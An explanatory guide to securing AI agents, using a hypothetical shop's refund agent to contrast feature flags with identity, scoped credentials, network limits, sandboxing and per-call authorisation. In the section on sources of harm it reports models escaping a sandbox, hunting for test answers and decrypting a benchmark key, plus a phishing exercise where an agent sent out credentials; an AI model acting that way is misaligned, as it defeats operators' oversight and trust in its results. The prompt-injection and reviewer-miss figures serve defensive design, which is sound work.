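# Layered access controls for AI systems: identity, scoped credentials, network isolation and sandboxing

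## What an AI agent can do, and what each kind of control decides

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting the model call tools and act on the results. A tool is a function that the program runs when the model calls it, such as one that queries a database, sends an email or issues a refund. Companies now give agents tools that reach customer records, payment systems and live servers, and the change has been quick. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services. A year earlier, it would have rejected the idea outright, according to *How we contain Claude across products*.

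Access controls limit what an agent can read, change, send or spend. Most come from ordinary computer security and are much older than language models. Engineers usually combine several so that a mistake in one does not expose everything. The layers are a verified identity for the agent, credentials with a narrow scope, rules on network connections, a confined place to run code, and a check on each tool call. Many teams also count feature flags as controls. A feature flag is a setting that selects which code path runs for which users and can be changed without redeploying the software. Engineers invented feature flags to release software gradually.

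A hypothetical shop uses a support agent to handle 200 tickets a day. The agent reads orders, runs short scripts on spreadsheets that customers attach, sends replies and issues refunds of up to $50. A feature flag enables the refund tool for 10% of tickets, or about 20 a day. The shop has 40,000 refundable orders averaging $60 each, so the average order exceeds the agent's refund limit.

### The agent loop

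Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The work then goes like this:

1. The program sends the model the ticket, the shop's instructions and a list of tools, with a description of the inputs each tool takes.
2. The model outputs a structured request: the name of a tool and its arguments, here an order lookup with the order number.
3. The program reads the request, runs the lookup and collects the result.
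4. The program sends the conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. The model outputs another request, perhaps for a $30 refund, and the cycle repeats until it outputs a final answer or the program stops the loop.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same round trip, with the code running on the application's side. So between steps 2 and 3 the refund is only text, and the program can run it, refuse it or hold it for a person. Tool-call authorisation happens at this point, when the program checks one proposed call, including its arguments, against a policy before running it.

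The program can also limit what the model can propose. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already has. If the program knows the order ID, the refund tool should not take one from the model, and code should supply it instead. OpenAI gives this advice for reliability, but it also helps security, because a model misled by hostile text cannot use the tool to refund a different order.

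Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and one kind of code execution on its own servers. A call to one of these tools usually reaches the shop's program only once the result is in, so the shop can't refuse the call before it runs. The shop's main decision is whether to enable these tools.

Engineers call the surrounding program the harness, and most security questions about an agent depend on what is inside the harness and what is elsewhere. Credentials belong with the harness or behind it. For example, a refund requires a secret token that the payment provider accepts, and the harness can attach that token without exposing it to the model. When the model writes a script to total a customer's spreadsheet, a machine has to run unreviewed code on an untrusted file. That code should run in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits the files, processes, devices and system calls available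 to it. Network connections start from several places. The harness connects to the model, the order database and the payment provider. The script in the sandbox may try to connect anywhere. Tools on the model provider's servers make connections that don't pass through the shop's firewall.

Anthropic learned the importance of this layout from its own service for hosting agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts that the early design put everything in one container, so model-generated code ran beside the credentials, and an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain them. The engineers moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where the sandbox couldn't reach them. They had considered issuing weaker tokens instead, but that relies on a guess about what a model can't do with a weak token, and such guesses become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's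 *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same split and treats a harness inside the sandbox as a convenience for prototypes. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) assumes that attackers will try both to inject instructions and to exfiltrate data.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start: with the user, with the model or with an outside attacker.

Users can be careless or malicious. A shop employee might tell the agent to skip a check that slows the queue, or approve a destructive command without understanding it. An employee might also set out to steal.

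A model can also act beyond its task without being asked. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a job, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were being run on to decrypt its answer key. More capable models make fewer simple mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid, so greater capability doesn't necessarily lower this risk.

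Outside attackers mostly rely on prompt injection, which is text in a prompt, file, web page or tool result that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. The shop is badly exposed because every ticket and spreadsheet comes from a stranger. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to an old weakness in conventional computers. Programs and data share the same memory, and confusion between the two has caused security holes for decades. The distinction is even less clear in an agent, because the text it reads also drives its planning.

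A developer also cannot have the model ignore every instruction it comes across. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a tool's documentation is meant to change what the agent does, and that a useful agent adjusts its plan to what it finds. They distinguish a helpful instruction from an attack by where the text came from and how much it changes the task, but an agent often has no reliable record of where the text came from.

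The three sources can also combine. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher phished an employee into starting a coding agent with a prompt that looked like routine setup but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because a legitimate user entered the attacker's prompt, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only two controls would have worked, both of which apply regardless of who is responsible for a request: a file boundary that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach, and egress control, which limits the outside destinations a program may connect to and the requests it may send them.

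### Why training does not set a limit

Developers train models to resist injected text, and operators write instructions such as "never refund more than $50". Both work fairly well. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but in a general Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

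Even a two per cent rate matters to a shop that takes 200 tickets a day from anyone with an email address. Fifteen attempts is a small number at that volume, and an attacker can try again with almost no effort. The shop's own rate could be higher or lower than the benchmark's, and the shop has no easy way to find out in advance.

A deeper problem is that training only makes the model less likely to request a wrongful refund. It doesn't remove the refund tool, cancel the token or close the connection to the payment provider, so if the model does make the request, it can still be carried out. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a rule instilled by training as a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context, and they suspect that provable defences resting on a component with only that kind of guarantee may be impossible. If a checker correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests,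 attackers will search for the other 1%.

Adding a second model as a supervisor helps but doesn't change this. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for its coding agent catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run, so about one in six gets through. Human supervisors also have limits. Users approved about 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the prompts piled up.

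Training still matters because it reduces how often the agent attempts something that the enforced limits would block. It may also be the only defence when the agent's permissions allow the harmful act, such as a rude reply or a $40 refund to a customer who is lying. But if the $50 refund cap exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent can still exceed it.

### What makes a check a security boundary

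A security boundary is a check that every request to a resource must pass and that the restricted program cannot alter. The standard account comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written with a panel of experts for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders out, but the panel assumed that the attacker already had a legitimate account and could run any program. An AI agent is in much the same position because it has legitimate access and runs code that nobody can predict.

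Their answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. If the check is off for some privileged program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
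- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can rewrite protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system didn't qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

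The same questions apply to the shop. Suppose a few lines of code in the refund tool compare each amount with $50. This check is tamper-proof only if the agent cannot edit the file that holds it. It is always invoked only if the refund tool is the sole route to the payment provider. If a script in the sandbox can find the payment token and open its own connection, it bypasses the check. The code is short enough to verify, but a language model set to judge refunds fails this third requirement because nobody can test it completely.

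Anderson's concept assumes that the system has correctly identified every user and that the hardware, premises and communication lines are sound. If an agent is misidentified, even a monitor that works correctly will apply the wrong permissions. Authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, therefore has to come before authorisation, which determines whether that requester may do this action on this resource now.

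*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, three of which recur in every layer of an agent's defences.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. This limits the damage from accidents and attacks, and leaves fewer programs to investigate when something goes wrong. The shop's agent needs to read orders but not delete them, so it should not hold a credential that allows both.

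Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. If at noon the shop withdraws the agent's right to issue refunds, the system shouldn't allow a refund that afternoon based on a check made in the morning.

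Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule grants it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If the shop forgets to list a permitted destination, the agent's work stops and someone soon complains. An omission from a list of forbidden destinations disrupts nothing, so it can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and they are hard to apply to agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent is given its task in a sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent told to comment on one issue in a software project. Under least privilege, it could only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then its working text contains material from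 strangers, which could influence any attempt to work out the new permissions. Wiping that text is safe but loses the work so far.

With complete mediation, it is hard to decide where to put the check, because a rule about mouse clicks does very little to control refunds. The shop's case is easy in this respect because the agent's job is narrow and its tools have names and arguments that a rule can refer to. That is a fair reason to prefer such tools to a general-purpose browser wherever the job allows.

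### The question each control answers

Each control answers a different question about the same refund or the same script.

| Control | Question | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | Is this released? | Does this ticket fall in the 10% that get the refund tool? |
| Agent identity | Who is asking? | Is this the support agent, or an employee, or some other agent? |
| Scoped credential | What may it do, where and until when? | Does this token permit refunds, at this payment provider, at this hour? |
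| Network control | What can it reach? | Can the script's machine connect to an unknown website? |
| Sandbox | What can its code touch? | Can the script open any file besides the customer's spreadsheet? |
| Tool-call authorisation | Is this call allowed? | May $30 go back on this order, for this ticket? |

An action can pass the control in one row of the table and fail the control in another. The genuine support agent, with a valid token and a permitted connection, can still propose a refund on the wrong order, and only the control in the last row would catch it. The flag in the top row keeps the refund tool away from 180 tickets a day, but the payment provider's servers do not check the flag. They accept any request that carries a valid token, so the flag's 10% setting does not by itself reduce the worst-case damage, which is the most an agent could read, change, send or spend with its controls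 as configured.

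## Decide what a feature flag may control, and what it must not

On nine tickets in ten, the shop's refund flag makes the harness leave the refund tool off the list it sends to the model, and the harness won't run a tool that isn't on the list. How far the shop can rely on this depends on how the harness gets the flag's value and what value it gets when something goes wrong.

### How a program gets a flag's value

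Teams usually keep their flags in a flag service, which gives staff a web page for changing them. The program includes a small library from the service and calls that library wherever the program's behaviour should vary. The library returns a value such as "on" or "off".

OpenFeature's *Flag evaluation*, part of a vendor-neutral standard for flag software, requires the program to pass two things: the flag's key, which is its name, and a default value. The program can also pass an evaluation context, a set of facts about the request such as a customer's ID or country. The shop's harness might pass the key "refund-tool", the default "off" and a context that contains the ticket number. A typical evaluation then runs as follows:

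1. The library finds the flag's settings, often in a copy that it keeps in the program's memory.
2. It compares the context with the flag's targeting rules. A rule might cover only tickets in English, but the shop's rule covers them all.
3. If the matching rule has a percentage, the library works out whether this ticket falls inside it.
4. If no rule matches, the library returns the value that the settings give for everyone else.
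5. If the evaluation fails, the library returns the default that the program passed in.

The percentage in step 3 relies on a hash, a function that turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* describes one version, in which the library hashes the key that identifies the user (or, in the shop, the ticket) together with the flag's key and a value specific to the flag. The result puts the ticket in one of 100,000 numbered buckets. A 10% rollout might take buckets 1 to 10,000. A ticket in bucket 7,204 then gets the refund tool every time and one in bucket 61,350 never does, and nobody has to keep a list of which tickets get it.

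This only works if the program passes a stable key. Without one in the context, the library for Cloudflare's flag service picks a bucket at random on every evaluation. If the harness didn't pass the ticket number and evaluated the flag on each turn of the agent loop, a ticket would have a 65% chance of getting the refund tool at least once in ten turns.

Even a correct percentage does little to stop someone who can try again. Each new ticket has its own 10% chance, so a customer who opens 22 tickets has about a 90% chance of getting the tool on at least one of them. Hashing the customer's email address instead of the ticket number would make extra tickets useless, but the customer could still get another chance by opening a second email account.

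### What happens when the flag service fails

The flag service will sometimes be unreachable. OpenFeature follows the principle that flag software should never cause the application to run abnormally, so when an evaluation fails, the program receives its default value and continues. That is sensible for a product carousel, but an authorisation check should refuse access when it cannot be completed. If a flag controls access, safety during an outage depends on a default that a developer wrote into the code, perhaps a year earlier and without considering outages.

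"Off" isn't always the safe value. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) recommends that "off" mean the old behaviour and "on" the new, which makes testing easier. But suppose the shop decides that an employee must approve every refund over $20, and releases the approval step behind a flag. Under this convention, if an outage makes the flag return "off", those refunds go through without approval.

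The word "default" can also mislead, because the flag's settings have their own default, which applies when the service is working but no rule matches. According to Cloudflare's *Evaluation reasons and error codes*, a disabled flag also returns its default variant, regardless of the targeting rules. So if the refund flag's default variant were "on", an employee who disabled the flag in a hurry would make the tool available for all 200 tickets.

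A flag's value may also be out of date. Unleash's *Runtime Control for AI Agents* recommends that each worker machine keep the rules in memory, because an agent may take thousands of small steps a minute and a network request at every step would slow it down. A change then takes effect on a worker only when its copy of the rules is updated, so a worker that loses contact with the flag service may go on using outdated rules, including one the shop has withdrawn. OpenFeature's *Provider* has standard labels for cached, stale, default and error results. The shop should log these labels with the values, since otherwise an "on" from a fresh rule looks the same as an "on" from a failure.

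### The kind of flag that looks like a permission

Hodgson, who calls flags "toggles", sorts them into four kinds by how long they last and how often their value changes between requests.

| Kind | Purpose | Usual life | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Ship unfinished code without exposing it | A week or two | Hide a half-built exchange tool |
| Experiment | Compare two versions on different groups of users | Hours or weeks | Try two styles of reply |
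| Ops | Let operators turn a feature down or off quickly | Mostly short, but a few are near-permanent | Stop running scripts when the servers are overloaded |
| Permissioning | Give certain users a different product | Often years | Offer order tracking by chat to paying members |

Feature flags are confused with authorisation mostly because of the permissioning toggle, which depends on who the user is, can stay in place for years, and has "permission" in its name. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a book on feature flags, adds to the confusion by describing flags as a way to deploy code while "restricting access—through configuration—to only a subset of users".

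But Hodgson's examples are premium features for paying customers and early versions for staff and volunteers. If one of those flags has the wrong value, somebody gets a feature they haven't paid for or an unfinished one. A company can reasonably accept some of these mistakes in return for convenience. A team that has used permissioning toggles for years without trouble may then put a refund tool behind one, where a wrong value costs money and an attacker has a reason to cause it.

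### Flags against the three requirements

Feature flags, as teams ordinarily use them, fail all three requirements of a reference monitor, mostly because of habits that are good practice for releasing software.

A check that enforces a security boundary must always be invoked. *Feature Flag*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, advises developers to put flags only on the entry points that lead users to a new feature, rather than on every code path in it. Fewer checks are easier to maintain and to remove later. Hodgson likewise suggests placing many flags at the edge of the system, where a flag might just hide a button, and he notes that the unreleased feature may sit at a public web address that users are unlikely to find. Hiding the button is enough to control a release but not to enforce a boundary, because an attacker can go straight to the address.

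In the shop, the harness evaluates the flag when it builds the list of tools. But the payment provider also accepts refunds from a nightly job that handles returned parcels and from the page that employees use, and neither calls the flag library. If the harness evaluates the flag only once, at the start of a ticket, and an employee switches the flag off two minutes later, the model still has the refund tool for the rest of that ticket. NHI Mgmt Group (2026), which publishes guidance on software and machine identities, says in its summary of a webinar on flags and authorisation that the application must check permission at the point of action, and that reviewers should find out whether a direct request to the underlying service bypasses the flag.

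Tampering with flags is possible in several places. The flag library runs inside the program it is supposed to restrict. This is a small risk in the shop, because the harness runs outside the sandbox, where scripts can't reach its memory. It is a serious risk for a coding agent that shares a laptop with its harness and settings files, because the agent can change its own flags if it can edit those files.

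The context is another weak point. Under OpenFeature's *Evaluation context*, the calling program supplies the facts used for targeting, and the library cannot independently check them. If the shop adds a rule that gives the refund tool to "trusted" customers and lets the model fill in that field after reading the ticket, a customer could get the tool by writing a persuasive ticket. Code should fill in such fields from the shop's own records, for the same reason it should fill in the order number.

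Some systems also let testers override a flag for a single request with a cookie or part of the web address. Hodgson warns that curious or malicious users may do the same, and that cryptographically signing the overrides reduces this risk but adds complexity and attack surface.

People can also change the settings. As a flag moves from development to experiment, Hodgson expects control of it to pass from developers to product staff, probably through a web page. That suits a flag for button colours, but a product manager who drags the refund flag's slider from 10% to 100% changes who can pay out the shop's money, quite possibly without anyone in finance or security hearing about it.

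An agent may also be able to edit flags. Unleash offers a server that lets AI coding assistants create flags and set rollout percentages. This is useful for a developer who wants to put a new tool behind a flag. But an agent with that connection can widen a rollout, so its limits should not depend on any flag it can edit. The shop's support agent should not hold a credential for the flag service at all.

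Flags are also hard to verify. Even if the flag library is short, its behaviour depends on the rules, the context, the cached copy, two sorts of default and every other flag. With 20 on/off flags, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Hodgson says a team can test the few combinations it expects to use, because most flags don't interact. He is right about releases, where the likely combinations are the ones that matter, but an attacker can look for an unlikely one.

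### A flag that is off leaves the credential valid

Suppose the shop finds that the agent has been paying refunds on stolen orders, and an employee switches the flag off. The harness stops offering the refund tool from the next ticket, but the token still works for any holder, such as the nightly job or an attacker who copied it last week.

Switching the flag off stops the agent from issuing refunds by its usual route, possibly within seconds. To make refunds impossible, the shop has to cancel the token at the payment provider or block the requests before they get there. In an emergency it makes sense to switch the flag off first, but it is a mistake to close the incident before the shop has also cancelled the token or blocked the requests.

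### Knight Capital's reused flag

The best-documented feature flag disaster happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012, and involved no attacker. The firm's automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events almost hour by hour.

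Knight's developers were adding code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and they reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, developers had moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and nobody retested Power Peg. Without that count, Power Peg could not stop once an order was complete.

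In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check. When trading opened, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes", which ran the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

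The flag was only one cause of the failure. A second technician could have caught the server that the deployment missed, and 97 automated emails mentioning Power Peg went out before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The flag had the right value on all eight servers, but on one of them that value selected the wrong code. A flag service can therefore report that a flag is on everywhere even when nobody knows what turning it on will do.

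Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code was still there and orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers began running Power Peg too. A rollback is safe only if the code it restores is safe, and Knight hadn't tested its old code for years.

Knight had no limit beyond the router that applied whatever the flag selected. The SEC found no adequate check just before orders went to the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main risk monitor displayed positions after the trades and relied on people to notice problems. A hard stop at even a hundred times that limit would have made the loss much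 smaller. The shop's equivalent is a cap on total refunds, enforced where the refund tool's code can't bypass it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and said it would not make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This was the same kind of release decision as turning on a feature flag for a short list of users.

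Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cited a source who said that a handful of people in a private online forum had reached the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The source supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group avoided using Mythos for cybersecurity tasks.

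Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. The source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models remains unconfirmed. The investigation was still open, and it wasn't clear which vendor was involved, when Jungco wrote *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that April.

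None of these accounts mentions a feature flag, so the case isn't evidence that one failed. It is useful because it separates deciding who gets access from enforcing that decision, which a flag combines. Anthropic had decided who should have the model, but somebody then had to enforce the decision on every request, everywhere the model could be reached, including on a vendor's machines. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) locates the failure in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. If the reporting is right, a credential issued for one purpose also gave access to a model that its holder's friends were never meant to use, and they got in even though the model's address was unpublished.

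David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He reckoned that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Each of the 50 or so names on the release list is an organisation, so the list doesn't identify which employees and contractors will be sending requests. Identifying them requires checking each person's identity and permissions where the requests arrive.

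### What flags are good for

Flags are still worth using, mainly because nobody can predict from tests exactly how an agent will behave on real work, so it helps to expose a little of the work at a time. Suppose the shop's agent mishandles one refund ticket in a hundred. With the flag at 10%, the agent handles 20 tickets a day, and the shop will see about three mistakes in the first two weeks. At 100%, it would see about 28. The shop learns about the problem either way, but the smaller rollout does less damage. This applies to ordinary mistakes, which occur at random, but not to attacks, because attackers look for the tickets on which the agent has the tool.

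Flags can also turn off a single feature quickly. An employee can remove the refund tool while the agent keeps answering questions about deliveries. Hodgson worked with an online retailer that kept flags for many non-critical features so that it could switch those features off just before a popular product went on sale.

FeatBit, which sells feature flags, makes its version of the argument in *Why Agent Systems Need Feature Flags, Not Just Permissions*. Changing a credential or a network rule usually means going through a security or platform team, while the people running a trial need to change who is in it the same week. FeatBit argues that a company with only permissions to work with will tend to grant too much too early or hold back something harmless. It suggests releasing an agent's abilities in stages. At first the agent only proposes actions and the program logs them. Later it may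 read, then write drafts, then act with a person's approval, and finally take one measured and reversible action on its own.

Even FeatBit, which sells flag software and is enthusiastic about flags, sets the same limit on them as the sceptics. It says that permissions define the most an agent can ever reach, that flags choose what is active within that, and that a flag should never be the only thing preventing forbidden access.

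Unleash, another vendor, goes further and says flags can build "hard execution boundaries" around an agent's tools. It is right to put the control at the point where the program is about to run a tool, and it also lists authorisation and containment as necessary layers. But a flag that a worker evaluates from its own memory is a hard boundary only if the worker is the sole route to the resource, the agent can't affect the worker or the settings, and a failure results in a refusal.

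A team could meet those conditions with a separate service that holds the payment token, evaluates the flag before every refund, and refuses whenever the result is an error or too old. That would be a good design, but the service would be the boundary and the flag would be one of its inputs. The service could still refuse a $500 refund if the flag were removed, but the flag would protect nothing on its own.

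### Ask what happens if the flag is on for everyone

For any flag on an agent, then, the useful question is what the agent could do if the flag were on for everyone. There's no need to settle how likely that is. An outage, a bad default, a stale copy, a slip on the settings page and an attack can all produce it, and the answer is the same in each case. The shop can work through it in an afternoon:

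1. List every action the agent can take. Start from its credentials, its network connections and the machine that runs its scripts, because the list of tools shows only what the shop intended.
2. For each flag, note where the program evaluates it, who can edit it, what the program does if the evaluation fails, and how old a cached value can get.
3. Assume that the flag is on for every user and every ticket, and write down the worst result in money, records or messages.
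4. If the shop could live with that result, the flag is enough. If not, put a control somewhere else, and repeat step 3 with the new control in place.

The answers for the support agent vary a lot.

| Action behind a flag | Worst result if on for everyone | Control needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Use a friendlier style of reply | 200 awkward replies a day | None |
| Read orders | Any customer's address ends up in a reply to a stranger | A credential that opens only the orders for this ticket |
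| Run scripts on spreadsheets | A hostile script reads the machine's files and sends them out | A sandbox and limits on outgoing connections |
| Send replies | The shop's address sends fraud emails to anyone | A check that the recipient is the customer who wrote in |
| Issue refunds | Up to $2.4 million leaves the account | A limited token, a check on each refund and a cap on the total |

The shop expects 20 tickets a day to have the refund tool, at up to $50 each, so its staff may think of the risk as $1,000 a day. With the flag on for everyone, it rises to $10,000 a day if the agent makes only one refund per ticket. But the flag doesn't enforce one refund per ticket, so an agent working through all 40,000 refundable orders could pay out as much as $2 million without breaking the $50 limit. Something that bypassed the limit by using the token directly could refund every order in full, for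 a total of $2.4 million at an average of $60 per order.

### A flag may narrow authority but never grant it

The design rule that follows is that a flag may narrow an agent's authority but never grant it. An action should go ahead only if the authorisation check allows it and the flag is on. Written as sets, if *A* is everything that the agent has authority to do and *F* is everything that the flags currently allow, the agent can do what is in both:

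*A* ∩ *F* ⊆ *A*

Whatever happens to the flags, the agent can't take any action outside *A*. In the worst case, *F* contains every possible action and the agent can do everything in *A*, which the shop has already judged acceptable.

Developers can easily break this rule in code. For example, one might write that if the refund flag is on, the harness should use the finance team's token instead of the agent's own. That flag adds to *A*. A flag called "skip approval" also adds to *A*, because turning it on removes a check. The shop can reverse that flag so that it adds a check. The fixed policy then requires approval for refunds over $20, and the flag may extend the requirement to all refunds when there is trouble. If the flag service fails, the shop at worst returns to the fixed policy. This also fixes the earlier problem with the approval step. Once the shop has tested a safeguard and means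 to depend on it, it should remove the flag and leave the safeguard permanently on.

The shop would limit the agent's refund authority to what it could tolerate with the flag on for all 200 tickets. Each refund must be for the order on the current ticket and no more than $50, and the total can't exceed $1,000 a day. A service outside the agent's reach holds the token and enforces all three limits. The flag then determines which 10% of tickets can use that authority. If someone sets it to 100% by mistake, the agent reaches the daily limit by lunchtime, the service refuses further refunds, and customers complain.

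This sacrifices some of the speed that makes flags attractive. When the trial goes well and the product manager wants to move to 50%, someone responsible for the money will first have to raise the $1,000 cap. The shop could avoid that delay by setting the cap at $10,000 from the start, if it could stand to lose that much in a day. It shouldn't tie the cap to the rollout percentage, because the flag would then be granting authority again.

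## Give each agent its own identity

The service that holds the shop's payment token must identify the caller before it can apply the right limits. For example, the nightly returns job may refund $300 for a returned parcel, but the support agent may not. An agent identity is a verifiable identifier that distinguishes a particular agent from its user and from other agents. Many companies run agents without one, using an account that other programs already use or an employee's login.

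### What goes wrong with a shared or borrowed account

Suppose the support agent, the nightly job and the stock-ordering system all use "shop-backend", a service account (an account for programs rather than people). The finance team finds 60 refunds under that name for orders that nobody returned. A hostile ticket may have misled the agent, the nightly job may have a bug, or someone may have copied the password. While staff compare timestamps to find out which, they can't cut off the agent without also stopping the nightly job and the stock orders.

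Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team in a hurry that gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered bank details for suppliers. Staff have to piece together what happened from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which gives a clear account on its own. Most of the damage comes from the broad permissions, and an agent with its own identity and the same permissions could have placed the same orders. But the auditors would have known which program placed them, and the company could have revoked access for that program alone.

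An agent that uses a person's login causes a different confusion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies about agent identity in 2026. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post from that August that draws on their answers, says people commonly hand their own credentials to agents. Developers also run agents on their laptops under their own accounts, which gives the agents access to everything the developers can reach. Some agents can ask the user for more information partway through a task, and a badly designed one may ask for a password.

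If Priya, who manages the shop's support team, lent the agent her login, the records would show the agent's refunds as hers, and she couldn't prove that she hadn't issued them. She could also steal from the shop and blame the agent. To cut the agent off, the shop would have to change her password and lock her out too.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a program

A separate username and password for the agent would fix much of this. The refunds would appear under the agent's name, and the shop could disable that account alone. But a password proves only that the sender has it. The same is true of an API key, a secret string that a program sends with its requests. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Encrypting the password doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then needs another secret to decrypt it.

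Workload identity removes the need for that first secret because the platform confirms the identity of each workload, or running program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

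In SPIFFE, each workload has a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`. The first part is the trust domain, meaning the organisation that vouches for the name, and the shop chooses the rest. The name comes in a short-lived cryptographic document called an SVID, which can be a certificate or a signed token. With certificates, the process works like this:

1. An administrator registers the support agent's harness on the SPIRE server. The entry pairs the agent's name with facts that the program must match, such as the machines it may run on, its operating-system account and the hash of its container image. The hash is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the packaged software.
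2. Each machine runs a small helper program. (SPIRE's developers call it an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The harness starts and asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only on that machine. It doesn't send a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up that process's account and container image. The harness doesn't supply these facts, so it can't lie about them.
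5. If the facts match the entry, the helper gives the harness a private key and an SVID that the server has signed. The SVID lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it expires.
6. The harness connects to the refund service and presents the SVID. The refund service checks the signature and the expiry time, and makes the harness prove that it holds the matching private key.
7. The refund service reads the name and looks up what the support agent may do.

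Engineers call the checks in steps 2 and 4 attestation. The nightly job goes through the same steps and gets its own name, so the refund service can apply different limits to it. An attacker who finds last week's SVID in a backup can't use it because it has expired. The token form of SVID is weaker because its holder doesn't have to prove possession of a private key, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

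### What attestation proves

A valid SVID shows that the request came from the registered software, on a registered machine, within about the last hour, but not that the model is following the right instructions. If a hostile ticket causes the model to refund the wrong order, every check in the list still succeeds. More generally, Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

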